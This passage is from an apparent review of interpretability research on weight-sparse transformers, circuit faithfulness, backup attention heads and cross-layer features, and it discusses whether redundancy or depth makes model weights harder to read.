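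Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reduced the number of connections by keeping nearly all weights at zero during training, then pruned the model separately for each task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss. One circuit chooses the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code. One MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output.

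At a fixed size, sparser weights made models less capable, although larger models had a better tradeoff between capability and readable circuits. Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the circuits could be interpretable yet unfaithful to the model's actual computation. Pruning searches for a small set of parts that is enough for the task, but the full model may normally use other parts, or several sets at once. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that sparse training makes small working circuits possible, but weaker evidence that each circuit is the whole mechanism.

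### Is redundancy a bigger obstacle than depth?

Some of these results suggest that weights are hard to read mainly because training spreads one function over many parts. The loss rewards correct predictions but doesn't require a model to compute each function in only one place. Elhage and colleagues noted that even in a one-layer model, a head may have a weight of zero for some connection because another head already provides it. A researcher who reads one head at a time would misjudge both heads.

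Kamath and colleagues ran into this difficulty in a large model. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the prediction of "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as backup heads do.

Features also repeat across layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features at layer 1. If the steps only amplify the same signal, the chain makes the model look more complicated than it is. But merging features that appear to repeat can also remove a real part of the mechanism. In this case, the shorter graph hid an exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one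 another.

The one-layer model is hard to read even though it has only one layer, which gives some support to the view that depth isn't the main obstacle. Its many helpful weights aren't necessarily redundant, because each may make a small contribution that no other weight provides, as the three paths to "E" did. Turner and colleagues mostly removed weights individually or in order of effectiveness, which doesn't show which weights could replace one another.

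Depth also makes redundancy worse, because it takes more than one layer for a later head to compensate for an earlier one or for a signal to be amplified repeatedly. Redundancy is probably a greater obstacle than depth to locating the parts responsible for an ability, because a removal test can fail even in a short circuit. Depth seems at least as serious an obstacle when following a computation from input to output, since unexplained errors accumulate. Training models of different depths with the same restriction on their weights would help separate the two effects, provided the researchers also tested whether the rest of the model could perform the task without the circuit.
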